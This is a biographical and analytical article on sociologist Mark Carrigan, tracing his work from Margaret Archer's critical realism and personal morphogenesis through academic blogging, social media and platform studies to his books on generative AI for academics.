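# Mark Carrigan: a sociologist's career from social theory and digital scholarship to generative AI

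## Training in social theory and work with Margaret Archer

Mark Carrigan is a British sociologist and Senior Lecturer in Education at the University of Manchester. He writes about social theory, how academics use digital platforms and, since 2023, generative AI in universities. Digital platforms are services, such as social networks, that collect data about their users and set the terms on which those users interact. Before chatbots arrived, Carrigan spent well over a decade on a theory of how people decide what to do with their lives, and he still uses that theory when he writes about chatbots.

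### From philosophy to a doctorate in sociology

Carrigan started out in philosophy. In his own account on the University of Warwick's website, he describes an undergraduate degree at University College London that he had not enjoyed, then a move to Warwick in 2006 for a master's in Continental philosophy. One of his options was a two-term module in philosophy and social theory with Margaret Archer (1943–2023), a sociologist who spent most of her career at Warwick and became the first woman president of the International Sociological Association. The module led him to give up a planned PhD in political philosophy, for which he had already agreed a supervisor, and take an MA in social and political thought instead. He then found that he wanted to do empirical research, switched to an MA in social research, and went on to write a part-time doctorate in sociology with Archer as supervisor.

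Sources differ on the name of Carrigan's degree. The University of Manchester's staff profile lists a "Doctor of Social Science", awarded on 1 September 2014, for a thesis entitled *Becoming Who We Are: Personal Morphogenesis and Social Change*. But Carrigan called it a "part-time PhD in Sociology" in a piece on Warwick's site, written soon after he finished, and Carrigan (2013), in *Becoming Who We Are*, a post on his own site, said he was nearly halfway through the fifth and final year of a part-time PhD. So it was a PhD, and Manchester's label is probably just a category in a staff database.

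The thesis grew out of a question he brought from philosophy about how people become who they are. A second post with the same title, Carrigan's *Becoming Who We Are* (2014), gives the fullest account of how he pursued it. He mainly criticised Anthony Giddens, the British sociologist whose work on "detraditionalisation" holds that inherited ways of life have lost their influence and people have to put together lives for themselves. Carrigan thought Giddens lacked a usable account of the person. The individual in Giddens's theory swings between cold calculation and existential dread, and the theory doesn't explain why people respond differently to the same change. Researchers who bring such a theory to their interviews tend to treat each one as an example of a broad trend, when the interesting problem is how the trend came to affect that particular person.

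His alternative was to follow a few people closely. In *My PhD in 60 seconds*, Carrigan (2011) describes surveying 250 undergraduates, choosing 18 of them, and interviewing each once a term until the end of their second year about anything that was going on in their lives. He wrote up four of the 18 in depth, asking how each student had become the person they were by the end of the fieldwork. He divided the answer into cycles, each covering the situation the student started from, what they made of it and did about it, and how they changed. Most of the four had completed one cycle and were partway through another when the interviews stopped. He calls this process, in which a person changes over time through deliberation and its results, "personal morphogenesis". When the person stays the same, the term is "morphostasis".

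The case studies cannot count as a test of the approach, because Carrigan built it partly from them. He called its combination of individual biography and heavy theory "the most intellectually unfashionable thing I could imagine".

### Critical realism and the internal conversation

The theory came from Archer and belongs to critical realism, a philosophy of social science which holds that social structures are real, have causal powers and exist independently of what people believe about them. The University of Warwick's *critical realism* page places it between positivism, which looks for law-like regularities, and interpretivism, which gives up on causes and asks what things mean to people. The Critical Realism Network's *What is Critical Realism?* (2017) calls it a "meta-theoretical position" and says it is hardly a theory at all, "because it explains nothing". It describes what science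 and social science are doing, and researchers have to supply their own explanations.

Critical realism took hold in British sociology partly through an argument with Giddens. Healy (2013), writing from outside the movement in *A Word on Critical Realism*, says that some sociologists wanted a respectable way of saying that structures are real, that the philosopher Roy Bhaskar supplied one, and that Archer fitted his vocabulary to a critique of Giddens she had already begun. Archer's own chronology also puts her work first. In an interview, Archer and Morgan's *Contributions to realist social theory* (2020), she traces her method to her 1979 book on the origins of state education systems and says she did not meet Bhaskar until the mid-1980s.

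That method is the morphogenetic approach, and schools are still the easiest example to explain it with. In the 1960s England and France both had schools, universities, teachers and textbooks, but the French system was centralised and the English one was not. Archer explains such a difference by working backwards, asking who fought whom over education and what each side wanted. Those motives make sense only in light of an earlier situation, in which churches, for example, owned the buildings and supplied the teachers. In chronological order, existing structures condition people, people act, and their actions reproduce or change the structures, which then condition the next round of action. Once France had a centralised system, most change had to go through national politics and came intermittently. English teachers could begin changes themselves, and reform there was piecemeal.

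Archer disagrees with Giddens, who treats structure and agency as two sides of one process. She argues that a structure always exists before the actions that change it, and the changed structure always comes after them, so a researcher can separate structure from agency and ask how much each contributed.

Archer's three-stage model deals with the middle of the cycle, where a person has to make a decision. Suppose a hospital in another city offers a laboratory technician a better-paid job. The first stage is her objective situation, which includes the salary, the rents in the new city and the lack of senior posts where she lives now. None of these depends on what she thinks of them. The second is what she cares about, such as her skill at the bench and her elderly parents nearby. Distance becomes an obstacle only because she cares about her parents. In the third stage, she weighs her concerns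 against her circumstances and settles on a course of action. Archer calls this weighing reflexivity. In *Making our Way through the World*, her 2007 book on work and social mobility, she argues that social forces influence action through such deliberation, which she also calls the "internal conversation". A model with only two stages would go straight from the technician's circumstances to her behaviour, and would not easily explain why a colleague in the same position made the opposite choice.

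People also differ in how they deliberate, and Archer sorts the differences into four modes. Carrigan (2013), in *The Reflexive Imperative and Internal Conversation*, illustrates them with an expensive purchase, but the job offer serves as well:

- In the communicative mode, the technician needs other people to complete her thinking. She takes the offer home, talks it over with her partner and an old friend, and does nothing until they have had their say.
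- In the autonomous mode, she works it out alone, decides that the job is what she wants, and accepts the same day.
- In the meta-reflexive mode, she questions her own reasoning. Is promotion something she wants, or something she has learned to want? Would the new hospital do any more good than the old one?
- In the fractured mode, thinking makes things worse. She goes over it every night, gets more distressed, and finally lets the deadline pass or says yes on impulse.

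Everyone uses all four modes at times, though Archer holds that most people have one dominant mode at any point in their lives. A mode inclines people towards certain choices without forcing them. Chapter titles in Archer's 2007 book link the modes to careers, describing communicative reflexives as "working at staying put" and autonomous reflexives as "upward and outward bound".

In *Sketches From a Sociologist's Career*, Scambler (2024) accepts that agency has real effects but sides partly with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who attributed much of what people do to ingrained habit. Graham Scambler thinks people use their agency far less often than theorists assume and mostly follow paths that others have set. That seems a fair worry about Archer's theory, which relies so heavily on what people report of their own thinking. There is some evidence on the other side from Remelie (2023),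 who built survey measures of the four modes of reflexivity for a doctorate at Manchester Metropolitan University. Remelie found statistically significant links between students' reflexivity and their motivations, and takes this as a sign that Bourdieu's concepts leave something out, though the correlation does not show that the deliberation came first.

In *Actor centred sociology* (2014), Carrigan checked Archer's work against seven questions that the philosopher Daniel Little had set for any theory of the actor. He thought it was very strong on what motivates people and how they acquire those motives. He found much less in it on how people picture the world they act in, or on how the results and memory of their actions affect later decisions. One remedy he proposed was the concept of "reflexive technologies", which are ideas, sometimes built into a device, that people use to extend their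 capacity to deliberate. A diary would fit this description, as would much software, and his later work on platforms starts from roughly this idea.

### The research on asexuality

Alongside his doctorate, Carrigan ran a project on asexual people, which gave him a second group with which to refine his approach. He published the first findings as *There's more to life than sex?* (2011) in *Sexualities*. The data came from eight interviews, 174 online questionnaires and a close reading of asexual websites, forums and blogs. When they told others they were asexual, almost all the participants found that people explained it away, saying they had not met the right person yet or should have their hormones checked. Carrigan (2014), in *Working Paper*, puts this down to a "sexual assumption", the belief that everyone feels sexual attraction and feels it in much the same way.

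He also found a common path to identifying as asexual. People noticed that they differed from their peers, assumed that something was wrong with them, began to doubt that assumption, and arrived at an explanation they could accept, usually after finding other asexual people online. Everyone in the sample already identified as asexual, and he acknowledged that he had reached most of them through the internet. The data therefore excluded people who had the same doubts but came to a different conclusion.

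### In Archer's circle

By the time he finished his thesis, Carrigan was working with Archer at the Centre for Social Ontology, the research group she had founded, which was then at Warwick. They ran events together. *Workshop* (Carrigan, 2016) advertised a day at Warwick when Archer would explain the morphogenetic approach to researchers and hear about their projects. Carrigan also edited a selection of her papers, *Structure, Culture and Agency*, with Scambler and Tom Brock, and contributed *An interview with Margaret Archer about her life and work* (2016) to it.

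Carrigan's own contribution to the group's theory was to bring in social media. "The Fragile Movements of Late Modernity", his 2016 chapter in a volume Archer edited, is about what digital technology does to political movements, and it begins with their members, whom he calls "distracted people". He argues, roughly, that a group that wants to act together has to solve a coordination problem, and that groups that solve it slowly acquire the organisation to last. Social media let people assemble without solving it, so a movement that relies on them can fill a square quickly and still have little to hold it together afterwards. This is a claim about tendencies, which he reached by reasoning from Archer's theory of the person.

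Archer cited the phrase "distracted people" with approval in papers of 2021 and 2022, according to Carrigan's *Some notes on Margaret Archer's theorising of digital technology*. The notes are also fairly critical of her. Carrigan writes that she was gloomy about what platforms did to individuals, hopeful about what happened to culture once humanity's whole library went digital, and tended to write about "the internet" as though it were one thing. He takes the case of Shirin, a student in Archer's 2012 study, who found out online about the bursaries that got her away from an oppressive home. Shirin also gained knowledge and ambitions from the internet, including a fast-track career in the civil service, but none of the connections that would have helped her into one. Carrigan thinks it is useful to ask which service did what, and adds that Archer neglected the infrastructure that still controls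 access to digital culture.

Carrigan and the American sociologist Douglas Porpora edited a further volume, *Post-Human Futures*, which extended the group's interest in what makes someone a person to emerging technologies. Since Archer's death, Carrigan has become something like the custodian of her work. In *About Me*, he describes himself as her literary executor, joint coordinator of the Critical Realism Network and a trustee of the Centre for Critical Realism. He and Sebastian Raza organised a symposium on her legacy at Warwick in August 2024. *#MorphogeneticApproach* (2025), a collection of his social media posts, includes a plan to reread all her books with an online group between June and September 2026.

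Carrigan has also criticised critical realism. In *A rough draft of a new intellectual biography*, which dates from his time at the University of Cambridge, he complains that it suffers from "an excess of under-labouring". Under-labouring is Bhaskar's word for philosophy's job of clearing the ground so that scientists can get on with their work. Carrigan argues that critical realists have kept clearing the ground and have built an abstract, sometimes esoteric structure on it. He wanted the school to do more applied work and become easier for outsiders to follow.

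### *Platform and Agency*

This work eventually led to a book, *Platform and Agency: Becoming Who We Are*, which Routledge published in October 2025. In 2014 Carrigan meant to publish the thesis as separate papers and write a monograph called *Becoming Who We Are* later, when he felt able to. By late 2015, in *social media and constraints upon personal morphogensis*, he was asking how social media affect each phase of personal change. In *After 16 years and 7 months I've finished Platform and Agency*, Carrigan (2025) dated the book's start to September 2008, the month he began the PhD.

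The book differs from the thesis, however. According to the chapter abstracts in his posts, chapters two to five cover the same subjects as the doctorate: the critique of Giddens, Archer's theory of reflexivity, biography and personal morphogenesis. The next three introduce platforms and deal with the history of digital technology, individuals and movements. The final chapter is about how growing up among platforms affects people. The abstracts do not mention the 18 students.

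The central claim of *Platform and Agency* (Carrigan, 2026) is that platforms are structures in the realist sense, with powers of their own that shape what people do "without determining it", in the words of the publisher's summary. This avoids two positions that Carrigan (2018), in *Human agency beyond platform structuralism and platform voluntarism*, had already rejected: that users are products of a platform's design, and that a platform is whatever its users choose to do with it. Like the technician's job offer, a platform is part of the situation a person faces, and that person's deliberation mediates its effects.

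The new part of the argument is that a platform can also affect deliberation itself. The publisher names distraction, cultural abundance and multiplying communication channels as the three mechanisms. The abstract of the relevant chapter replaces distraction with the move of the cultural archive online and presents distraction as the result of all three, which makes better sense. More channels bring more messages to answer, and a constantly available archive, with more in it than anyone could read or watch, gives every choice endless alternatives. People cope by "cognitive triage", dealing with whatever is most urgent, and find it harder to get the long stretches of thought that a serious decision needs. The technician can now look up rents, read strangers' opinions of the hospital and message a dozen friends in an evening, which gives her more to consider but less uninterrupted time to do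 it. Carrigan calls the approach "adverbial" because it concerns how people think (distractedly) and leaves open what they think about.

He extends this to groups through the fragile movements of 2016. If individuals struggle to think things through and movements struggle to last, then a society has more trouble steering the technology that caused both problems. But he refuses to announce a new epoch or a new kind of human being, and in the chapter on growing up he is wary of talk of "digital natives". He thinks Giddens and his contemporaries declared the end of tradition too early, and he does not want to repeat the mistake with "the digital age". In the closing pages, he treats the vast investment in large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as a sign that change is speeding up, but he still leaves it to people to decide what to make of platforms.

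A fuller description of Carrigan's *Platform and Agency* presents platforms as a "fourth dimension" alongside structure, culture and agency. But if platforms are structures, they belong under the first of these, and it is unclear what a fourth adds. The phrase "without determining it" also rules out very little. The mechanisms give the claim some content because they have implications that researchers could check, for instance that movements which assemble through social media break up sooner than others of similar size. The abstracts offer conceptual argument and illustrative examples rather than tests of this sort, and the book is still rather abstract even though Carrigan wants critical realism to be less so.

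Its reception so far has been favourable but limited to Carrigan's academic circle. The endorsements on Routledge's page are from Porpora, who co-edited *Post-Human Futures* with Carrigan and calls him "a leading scholar" on the digital age, and from Emmanuel Lazega of Sciences Po in Paris, who has also edited a volume in the realists' series on new technology. No critical review from outside that circle has surfaced yet.

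## Blogging, social media and the digital university, 2010 to 2022

Carrigan began blogging before he became a sociologist. In *Are personal academic blogs a thing of the past?*, Carrigan (2022) says he started in 2003 as an undergraduate, went through a series of blogs on Blogger and moved to WordPress in 2010. By April 2022 the WordPress blog held 4,593 posts, ranging from quick comments on videos to long essays. Until 2017 he also ran The Sociological Imagination with Milena Kremakova, a group blog that shared things other sociologists might find interesting. He credits blogging with keeping his research going through years when hardly anyone employed him to do research.

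### From the LSE to Manchester

Much of his early paid work was online too. By November 2013, while finishing his doctorate, he was a research associate in the Public Policy Group at the London School of Economics (LSE), according to the School of Advanced Study's *The Social Scholar archive* (2013). He also edited one of the LSE's politics blogs and wrote regularly for its Impact Blog, which covers how research reaches people outside universities. In 2012 he co-founded the British Sociological Association's Digital Sociology group, according to the author biography on Porchlight Books' *Mark Carrigan* page.

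By February 2015 Carrigan was a Digital Fellow at *The Sociological Review*, a British journal, alongside his work at the Centre for Social Ontology. He describes himself as the journal's first Digital Engagement Fellow and says he led the development of its website. According to an undated Cambridge profile, CSaP's *Dr Mark Carrigan*, he worked at the journal for four years. A seminar listing from the University of Nottingham (2019) gives both the journal and the University of Cambridge as his affiliations that March, so the job overlapped with his next one. By May he was a postdoctoral research associate in Cambridge's Faculty of Education, according to Wolfson College's *Caught Between the Social Media machine and the Impact machine?* (2019).

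Carrigan probably started as a lecturer at Manchester between September 2020 and November 2021. The Loop's *Articles by Mark Carrigan*, the author page for a piece he published on 30 September 2020, describes him as a Cambridge sociologist. An article of 4 November 2021 gives his address as Manchester's Institute of Education.

### The blog as a shared notebook

Carrigan used his blog as a public notebook. A doctoral student doing the same might copy out a passage from a book, add a few lines on why it matters to her thesis, then tag and publish the post. When she plans a chapter a year later, she can click on the tag and find thirty such notes in order. Readers benefit too. Carrigan (2014) gives the example of a sociologist who posts extracts from human geographers, which may introduce other sociologists to work they would never have looked for.

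He and Pat Lockley turned this habit into an argument about publishing, borrowing the metaphors of the cathedral and the bazaar from open-source software (Lockley and Carrigan, 2011). The cathedrals are the papers and monographs that academics work on mostly in private and release once every few years. In the bazaar, academics would also publish blog posts, tweets and podcasts as they worked, and their papers and monographs would grow out of the conversations that followed. The LSE's editor called this "continuous publishing".

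A few months later, Carrigan (2012) reported that he had been posting brainstorms, notes on the literature, drafts of talks and passages cut from papers. He took more care over notes he knew people would read, and said his formal output had risen "a little bit" and his development of ideas a lot. This is one enthusiast's early impression, shared through the same kind of public writing he was assessing.

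People objected from the start to academics posting their own work online. Carrigan and Lockley (2011) considered the objection that this was vanity publishing with better technology, and answered that it let academics engage with more people and more productively. At a seminar in 2013, somebody asked about people stealing ideas from a blog. Carrigan replied that publishers liked blogs because they were free advertising. That addressed whether a publisher would still want the book, but not the risk of theft. By 2022 he was calling the fear of theft understandable. He conceded more to an audience member who told him that working in public did not suit everyone. In *There are many ways to keep a digital research journal*, Carrigan (2016) agreed that some research would be unwise or unethical to rehearse on a blog, and said his point was as much about writing regularly as about publishing.

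The sharpest exchange was about metrics. Lockley and Carrigan had welcomed the counts that online platforms produce, because universities could use them to recognise work outside journals. They compared Carrigan with the historian Niall Ferguson, who had almost 20,000 Twitter followers, followed nobody and had replied to no one in his last 200 tweets. Ferguson had 285 retweets and Carrigan 617, though it isn't clear that the two totals cover the same period. A commenter under the article responded with satire, inventing a "metric maximisation officer" for every department and a software package for "relentless self-promotion" that would write the papers, cite the author's friends and compile the evidence of impact. Carrigan answered, a little crossly, that they wanted more kinds of work to count and did not want any single number to decide what an academic was worth.

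In 2022 Carrigan admitted that research blogs were no closer to becoming as common as notebooks, as he had once imagined they might. Blogging takes time, social media had drawn away most of its audience, and newsletters were drawing away the rest. He was keeping his own notes in Roam, a private note-taking program, and maintaining his blog "for largely nostalgic purposes". But he thought group blogs were doing well.

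### *Social Media for Academics*

Carrigan's handbook *Social Media for Academics* came out of the same notes. He had been tagging posts with the phrase that became its title since 2012, and he describes those posts as a first draft to pick up and formalise later. Sage published the book in 2016 and a second edition in 2019.

In an early post, Carrigan (2012) advises academics to open a blog and a Twitter account and link the two, follow people whose work interests them, and discuss each new post until an audience forms. He says other people will then send contacts their way, and their books and papers will get more notice. He also used his own blog in place of a university profile page. In 2012 he called the combination of blog and Twitter "free and entirely within your own control", which was true of the blog at most, because a company owned Twitter and could change it at any time.

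By the second edition he was much warier. He and a later co-author cite that edition for the point that academics on social media don't know the size or intentions of their audiences, and that other people contest what they say more often as a result. His posts from the same year go further. The LSE's *Carrigan, Mark Alexander* page, a list of his writing there, dates "Why I've deleted my Twitter account" to 6 December 2019. Ten days later, in the LSE Impact Blog's *From hermits to celebrities* (2019), he accepted the cheerleaders' claim that social media gives everyone a voice, but argued that it also makes being heard much harder for anyone. A new lecturer can post as easily as a famous professor, but the professor still gets the attention. On this view, a tip that helps one academic stand out becomes less useful once everybody follows it, a limit that the 2012 posts ignored.

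*The Public and Their Platforms* (Bristol University Press, 2021), which Carrigan wrote with Lambros Fatsis, applies the criticism to public sociology, meaning sociology that addresses people outside the discipline. Carrigan's later articles draw three points from it. The first is that researchers can learn about platform companies by comparing what the companies say about themselves with what they do. Facebook, for example, plays down its role as a publisher by saying that it merely connects people. The second is that a huge potential audience is easier to find than the particular people who might use a piece of research. The third is that universities still treat platforms as a novelty from outside, although platforms have long been part of ordinary life.

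### Social media and the impact agenda

UK academics had a financial reason to be on social media, regardless of Carrigan's advice. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a periodic national assessment that helps decide how much research funding each university gets. In 2014 it began to require "impact case studies", short documents that trace a piece of research to some effect outside universities. The resulting pressure on academics to show such effects is called the "impact agenda". *Platforms and Institutions in the Post-Pandemic University* (Carrigan and Jordan, 2021) cites an estimate that a case study with the top grade brought in about £35,000 more than one a grade below.

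Katy Jordan, then at Cambridge, and Carrigan used the published case studies to see what universities did with social media. They searched all 6,679 for 42 terms, mostly the names of platforms, and 1,675 of them (25%) contained at least one. The share was 46% in the arts and humanities, 23% in the social sciences, 18% in the physical and mathematical sciences and 13% in biology and medicine. Imperial College London had the lowest share, at 3%, and Manchester had a notably high one, at 37%.

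The 25% figure needs careful interpretation because the search terms were broad. "Blog" returned 678 case studies, "Google Scholar", an academic search engine, returned 352, and "Twitter" returned 233. The sample would therefore have included a case study that gave only a Google Scholar citation count, which few people would call social media.

They then read 100 of the 1,675, chosen at random, and coded how they used the platforms. Some academics ran their own blogs or YouTube channels, and a few involved research participants through online discussions. A "surprisingly high proportion" simply gave mentions and totals as signs of conventional scholarly impact or of media appearances. Carrigan and Jordan call this use of metrics naive. Suppose a historian reports that a film about her research had 40,000 views. The figure depends partly on how often YouTube recommended the film, and it doesn't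 measure whether the viewers learned anything.

Their wider argument is that universities that copy these figures into official documents as evidence treat the platform as a neutral recorder of attention, when the company is steering that attention. A platform shows its users follower counts and retweets partly to keep them active, and keeps for itself the much fuller data it uses to decide who sees what. Carrigan and Jordan also describe a kind of lock-in, in which a platform becomes too hard to leave because users have put time into it and its categories have become the normal way to talk about reaching the public.

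Carrigan and Jordan expected the habit to spread because organisations with unclear goals tend to copy rivals that seem to be succeeding, and nobody was sure what "impact" meant. This is plausible, but data from a single assessment can't show universities becoming more alike, and the database does not include the grades. They acknowledge that their data were old and that their coding may have missed some uses. The 2021 article shows that universities had begun to recognise platform metrics, as Lockley and Carrigan had hoped in 2011, but in something like the way the satirical commenter had predicted.

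### The Post-Pandemic University

Covid-19 arrived while Carrigan and Jordan were working on that article. At Cambridge, Carrigan began studying the pandemic's effects on universities through the Post-Pandemic University project, an international network with an online magazine, podcasts and a conference series. The summary of his September 2020 piece for The Loop, a political science blog, reads "In 2020 we all became digital scholars overnight". He had expected academics to take up digital scholarship gradually, but now every seminar and supervision was online. He called the process "crisis platformization" and predicted a "digital-by-default" university, in which people would have to justify meeting face to face.

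In The Loop's *Academic blogging during a pandemic*, Carrigan presents blogging as a way to continue conversations that the pandemic had interrupted, and no longer tries to persuade academics that it is an exciting novelty. He also asks editors to make room for people who don't usually get a fair hearing and to keep the harassment common on social media out of their blogs.

The phrase "digital scholars overnight" is an exaggeration. Lecturing on Zoom is different from sharing unfinished research with strangers, which is what Carrigan had meant by digital scholarship for most of the previous decade. His own work is evidence against taking the phrase literally. The 2021 article describes academics' use of social media to communicate research as "relatively peripheral" beside the move online, and in his 2022 post he found personal blogging in decline. The pandemic made academics dependent on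 platforms, which is closer to what concerned him in the article with Jordan.

The project led to *Building the Post-Pandemic University* (Edward Elgar, 2023), which Carrigan edited with Hannah Moscovitz, Michele Martini and Susan Robertson. The book collects research on how technological and social disruption was changing universities. By the time it appeared, the platform academics had used most to talk to each other was in trouble.

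### Bluesky and the cost of leaving

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In *Social media has changed*, published on the LSE Impact Blog in April 2023, Carrigan argued that universities had finally made social media a normal part of the job just when it had stopped being worth the risk for many academics. Platforms were moving towards a "pay to play" model, while universities were still telling staff to "get your work out there".

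Carrigan was briefly hopeful about Bluesky, a rival that had begun as a project inside Twitter. In *Some thoughts on Bluesky*, published on 2 October 2023, he worried that academics would have to keep moving from one decaying platform to the next. On 19 October he still proposed it as a plausible successor in *Could Bluesky be the replacement for academic Twitter*. The next day he published *I have fairly rapidly argued myself out of enthusiasm for Bluesky*.

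In March 2025, Carrigan set out his settled view in *Bluesky will trap academics in the same way Twitter/X did* (Carrigan, 2025), arguing that commercial platforms deliberately make it hard to leave. An academic who has spent years building up 5,000 followers loses them by moving. Everyone else faces the same loss, so they all stay and put up with a worse service. Bluesky tries to solve this with an open protocol, a shared set of technical rules meant to let users move to another service and keep their connections. Carrigan replies that this technical possibility depends on a company's promise. Investors who have put in millions in the hope of a profit have little reason to make leaving easy.

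Carrigan thinks Bluesky was better than X at that stage. In *Interview with Science Magazine about academic Bluesky*, he says that algorithmic feeds reward people for getting a reaction, when they might otherwise try to earn their colleagues' respect. But he expects Bluesky to turn to advertising eventually, which would give it the usual reason to keep people online as long as possible, so on this account Musk is only part of the problem.

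Defenders of Bluesky point to its protocol. On Techdirt, a technology news site, a member of Bluesky's board argues that the protocol lets anyone build new services, including competitors to Bluesky. The board member was not replying to Carrigan and has an obvious interest in the matter. The technical essay *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* partly supports each side. By the essay's definitions, Bluesky is not meaningfully decentralised, but Bluesky's real aim is "credible exit", a realistic chance for users to leave if the company goes bad. Carrigan's argument depends on whether that chance will still exist when the company most wants to remove it, which nobody can determine from the protocol's design alone.

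There is decent evidence that leaving Twitter, now X, is hard. A study that Carrigan quotes in *Why did the Bluesky migration succeed where the Mastodon migration failed?* found that many academics who signed up to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, went back to Twitter because their history and contacts were there. In a 2025 survey by the publisher De Gruyter, many researchers had kept their X accounts for visibility but stopped posting. Yet "trap" is too strong a word, because so many people did move to Bluesky. Shiffman (2025) recommends Bluesky to scientists. An academic could take that advice and still accept most of Carrigan's argument, by keeping a mailing list or a blog in case they need to move again.

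### Who protects the academics?

Jordan and Carrigan's second study, *Views expressed here are my own and not those of the University* (2025), examines what universities do for staff who get into trouble online. In November 2022, they searched the websites of 160 UK institutions for social media policies that applied to staff. They found 60 policies they could read. Another 18 institutions seemed to have one behind a login, and they found nothing for the remaining 82. The median date on the policies was 2018. Most listed platforms as interchangeable examples, and several defined social media in almost the same words, perhaps copied from one template.

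Jordan and Carrigan used software to find which words occurred near each other in the texts, then read the passages about risk and harassment. Only nine of the 60 policies mentioned support for staff facing harassment on social media or explained how to report abuse from outside the university. The usual advice was to tell a line manager, who might not be trained to deal with it. By their count, the other 51 policies described harassment as something staff might do or, at most, something that happened between colleagues. That count looks too high, since they also report that the word "harassment" appears in only 38 policies. The 51 may be all the policies outside the nine, including those that never raise the subject.

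The nine are still very few. A university can include a lecturer's public engagement in its REF submission and have no plan for what to do if strangers threaten her. Carrigan and Jordan use Archer's theory to treat a policy as part of the circumstances in which an academic decides whether to post. They want more universities to write policies, and to write them with staff who have experienced abuse.

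Jordan and Carrigan accept that a university may deal with harassment elsewhere, for example in a dignity-at-work policy. But they say such policies tend to cover conduct inside the organisation, which leaves out anonymous members of the public. They also concede that their sample favours universities that publish their documents, so some of the 82 may have policies that outsiders can't see.

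## The turn to generative AI, 2023 to 2025

Carrigan first posted about chatbots in spring 2023, the same spring he warned academics about social media. The LSE list of his work includes a post on generative AI and academic writing on 14 March, the social media piece a month later, and "Are universities too slow to cope with generative AI?" on 27 April. Much of the alarm in universities after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was about students using it to cheat, but Carrigan was worried about how staff would use it. In *Generative AI and the unceasing acceleration of academic writing* (2023), he argued that academics who used chatbots as efficiency tools could publish even more, and that this raised questions about what the extra papers were worth.

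Carrigan was not yet much interested in the technology itself. In *How to enjoy writing #14* (2024), he recalls being "vaguely sceptical" of generative AI until GPT-4, which OpenAI released on the day that first post appeared. Before then, he had expected generative AI to have a large effect because it had so much money and political will behind it, but doubted that the technology mattered much otherwise.

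### A year of experiments

In June 2023 Carrigan discussed with ChatGPT whether a chatbot could be the partner that, in Archer's theory, communicative reflexives need to complete their thinking. He posted its answer in *ChatGPT and the future of communicative reflexivity* (2023). The answer listed benefits, including company for people who have trouble getting out, and risks, including dependence and further isolation. It also included the false claim that chatbots lack human biases and prejudices, which Carrigan did not challenge. He noticed that much of the answer repeated his own ideas, but he found the way ChatGPT developed them "really quite astonishing".

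He advised keeping one conversation open on a single topic, writing prompts at least a paragraph long, and responding to what the chatbot gets right or wrong. That August he made the same case on the LSE's blog. In *Superficial engagement with generative AI masks its potential contribution* (2023), he argued that people who give up after one prompt gets a poor answer have missed the more useful ways of working with a chatbot.

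The link with his earlier work is clearest in *Conversational AI as a tool for thinking-with* (2023). Carrigan remembers Twitter in its better days as a constant excuse to put half-formed ideas into words. Other people might reply with ideas of their own, but even when nobody did, writing the tweet had made the idea definite enough to work on. He thinks chatbots provide the same kind of occasion. He used to make more or less the same case for blogging, but the reader is now a chatbot, and that change matters more than he allows. He says in the same post that it is important for the occasion to be "at least in principle social", and a private chat with ChatGPT isn't, because no other sociologist will come across it and learn something.

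A week later, Carrigan wrote *9 ways to use use conversational agents as a tool for thinking* (2023), whose title continues "rather than a substitute for thought". That wording became the centre of his book. The uses the piece lists include finding contradictions in an argument and exposing hidden assumptions.

By May 2024 Carrigan was discussing his work almost daily with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. He describes these conversations as shorter, more frequent and less rewarding than those with his collaborators. He calls Claude an "interlocutor", a partner in conversation, but says a person can relate to Claude as an interlocutor without believing that it is one.

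### From one handbook to the next

Carrigan presented the resulting book, *Generative AI for Academics*, as a successor to *Social Media for Academics*. When he announced it to a mailing list of internet researchers, he said it combined sociological analysis with practical guidance in a similar way. The newer book also reuses four questions he had recommended for social media: whom an academic wants to reach, on what platform, why those people should be interested, and how to go about it.

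Academics on Twitter still had to write their own posts, but a chatbot can write posts, papers and reviews of papers for them. Carrigan therefore now had to say which parts of the work academics should keep for themselves.

He also brought in the criticism earlier than he had with social media, and the AI book has a chapter on ethics before any of the practical ones. Yet in a passage that Glessmer picks out in *Currently reading “Generative AI for Academics” by Carrigan (2024)*, Carrigan admits that he might have felt differently about the ethics of generative AI if he had thought hard about it before he started using it.

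Publisher's text that Carrigan posted in May 2024, in *Generative AI for Academics* (2024), lists him as a Lecturer. He was a Senior Lecturer by December, so he was probably promoted in between. According to his University of Manchester profile, he also co-leads the group Digital Education Manchester and is an AI Fellow at the university's Institute for Teaching and Learning.

### *Generative AI for Academics*

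Sage published *Generative AI for academics* (Carrigan, 2025) in December 2024. It has 180 pages, and its library record lists eight chapters. The first three cover universities, reflexivity and ethics, the next four each cover one area of academic work, and the last covers the future of the profession.

In the chapter on thinking, Carrigan suggests trying out ideas on a chatbot. One technique is "rubberducking", which he borrows from programmers who explain a problem aloud to a rubber duck on their monitor and often solve it in the process. Another is to have a chatbot summarise a draft, since a mistake in the summary may show where the draft is unclear. He is much more cautious about using chatbots to find and summarise research, and tells readers who think they might slip into bad habits not to ask chatbots for literature at all.

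In the chapter on collaborating, Carrigan describes using an LLM to take notes for a group, pick out the key points of a discussion or give feedback on how clear a message is. He has serious doubts about letting one analyse research data. It may invent things about the data, nobody can see how it reached its results, and it leans towards conventional interpretations because it learned from what people had already written. The last problem seems the worst for a sociologist, since the purpose of a study may be to find an interpretation that doesn't fit past trends.

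The chapter on communication is about the volume of messages academics receive. Carrigan suggests that before handing any of this work to an LLM, they ask whether it would save time, what they would use that time for, and whether any discomfort reflects a specific ethical concern or only a vague feeling. He also expects waves of AI-written spam and fraud that automated defences will sometimes catch up with but never beat. The chapter on engagement is about communicating with the public. Its most practical suggestion is to have an LLM write the first draft of a blog post based on a paper, after the academic has decided who the post is for.

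All four areas depend on the distinction Carrigan draws when he tells academics to find ways to "think with" generative AI and to avoid using it "as a substitute for thought".

In the chapter on thinking, Carrigan gives an example of using ChatGPT to think, which he also reproduced on his blog. He would dictate ideas to it for about twenty minutes before leaving for work, then read the response on the tram or later in the day. By then he often had new ideas about the subject. ChatGPT could also sort what he had said into themes. But he writes that "the simple act of dictation is itself the main point", and he could also have dictated to a voice recorder.

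Carrigan's own slides are the best example of substitution. Glessmer reports that he will let an LLM draft the summaries for a talk on work he has presented many times, but not for one on new work, because that would feel like "substituting the system's voice for my own". The request to the LLM is the same in both cases, but only in the first has he already done the thinking, and other people might not be able to tell this from the finished slides. The distinction can therefore guide a conscientious academic, but an editor or examiner would struggle to enforce it.

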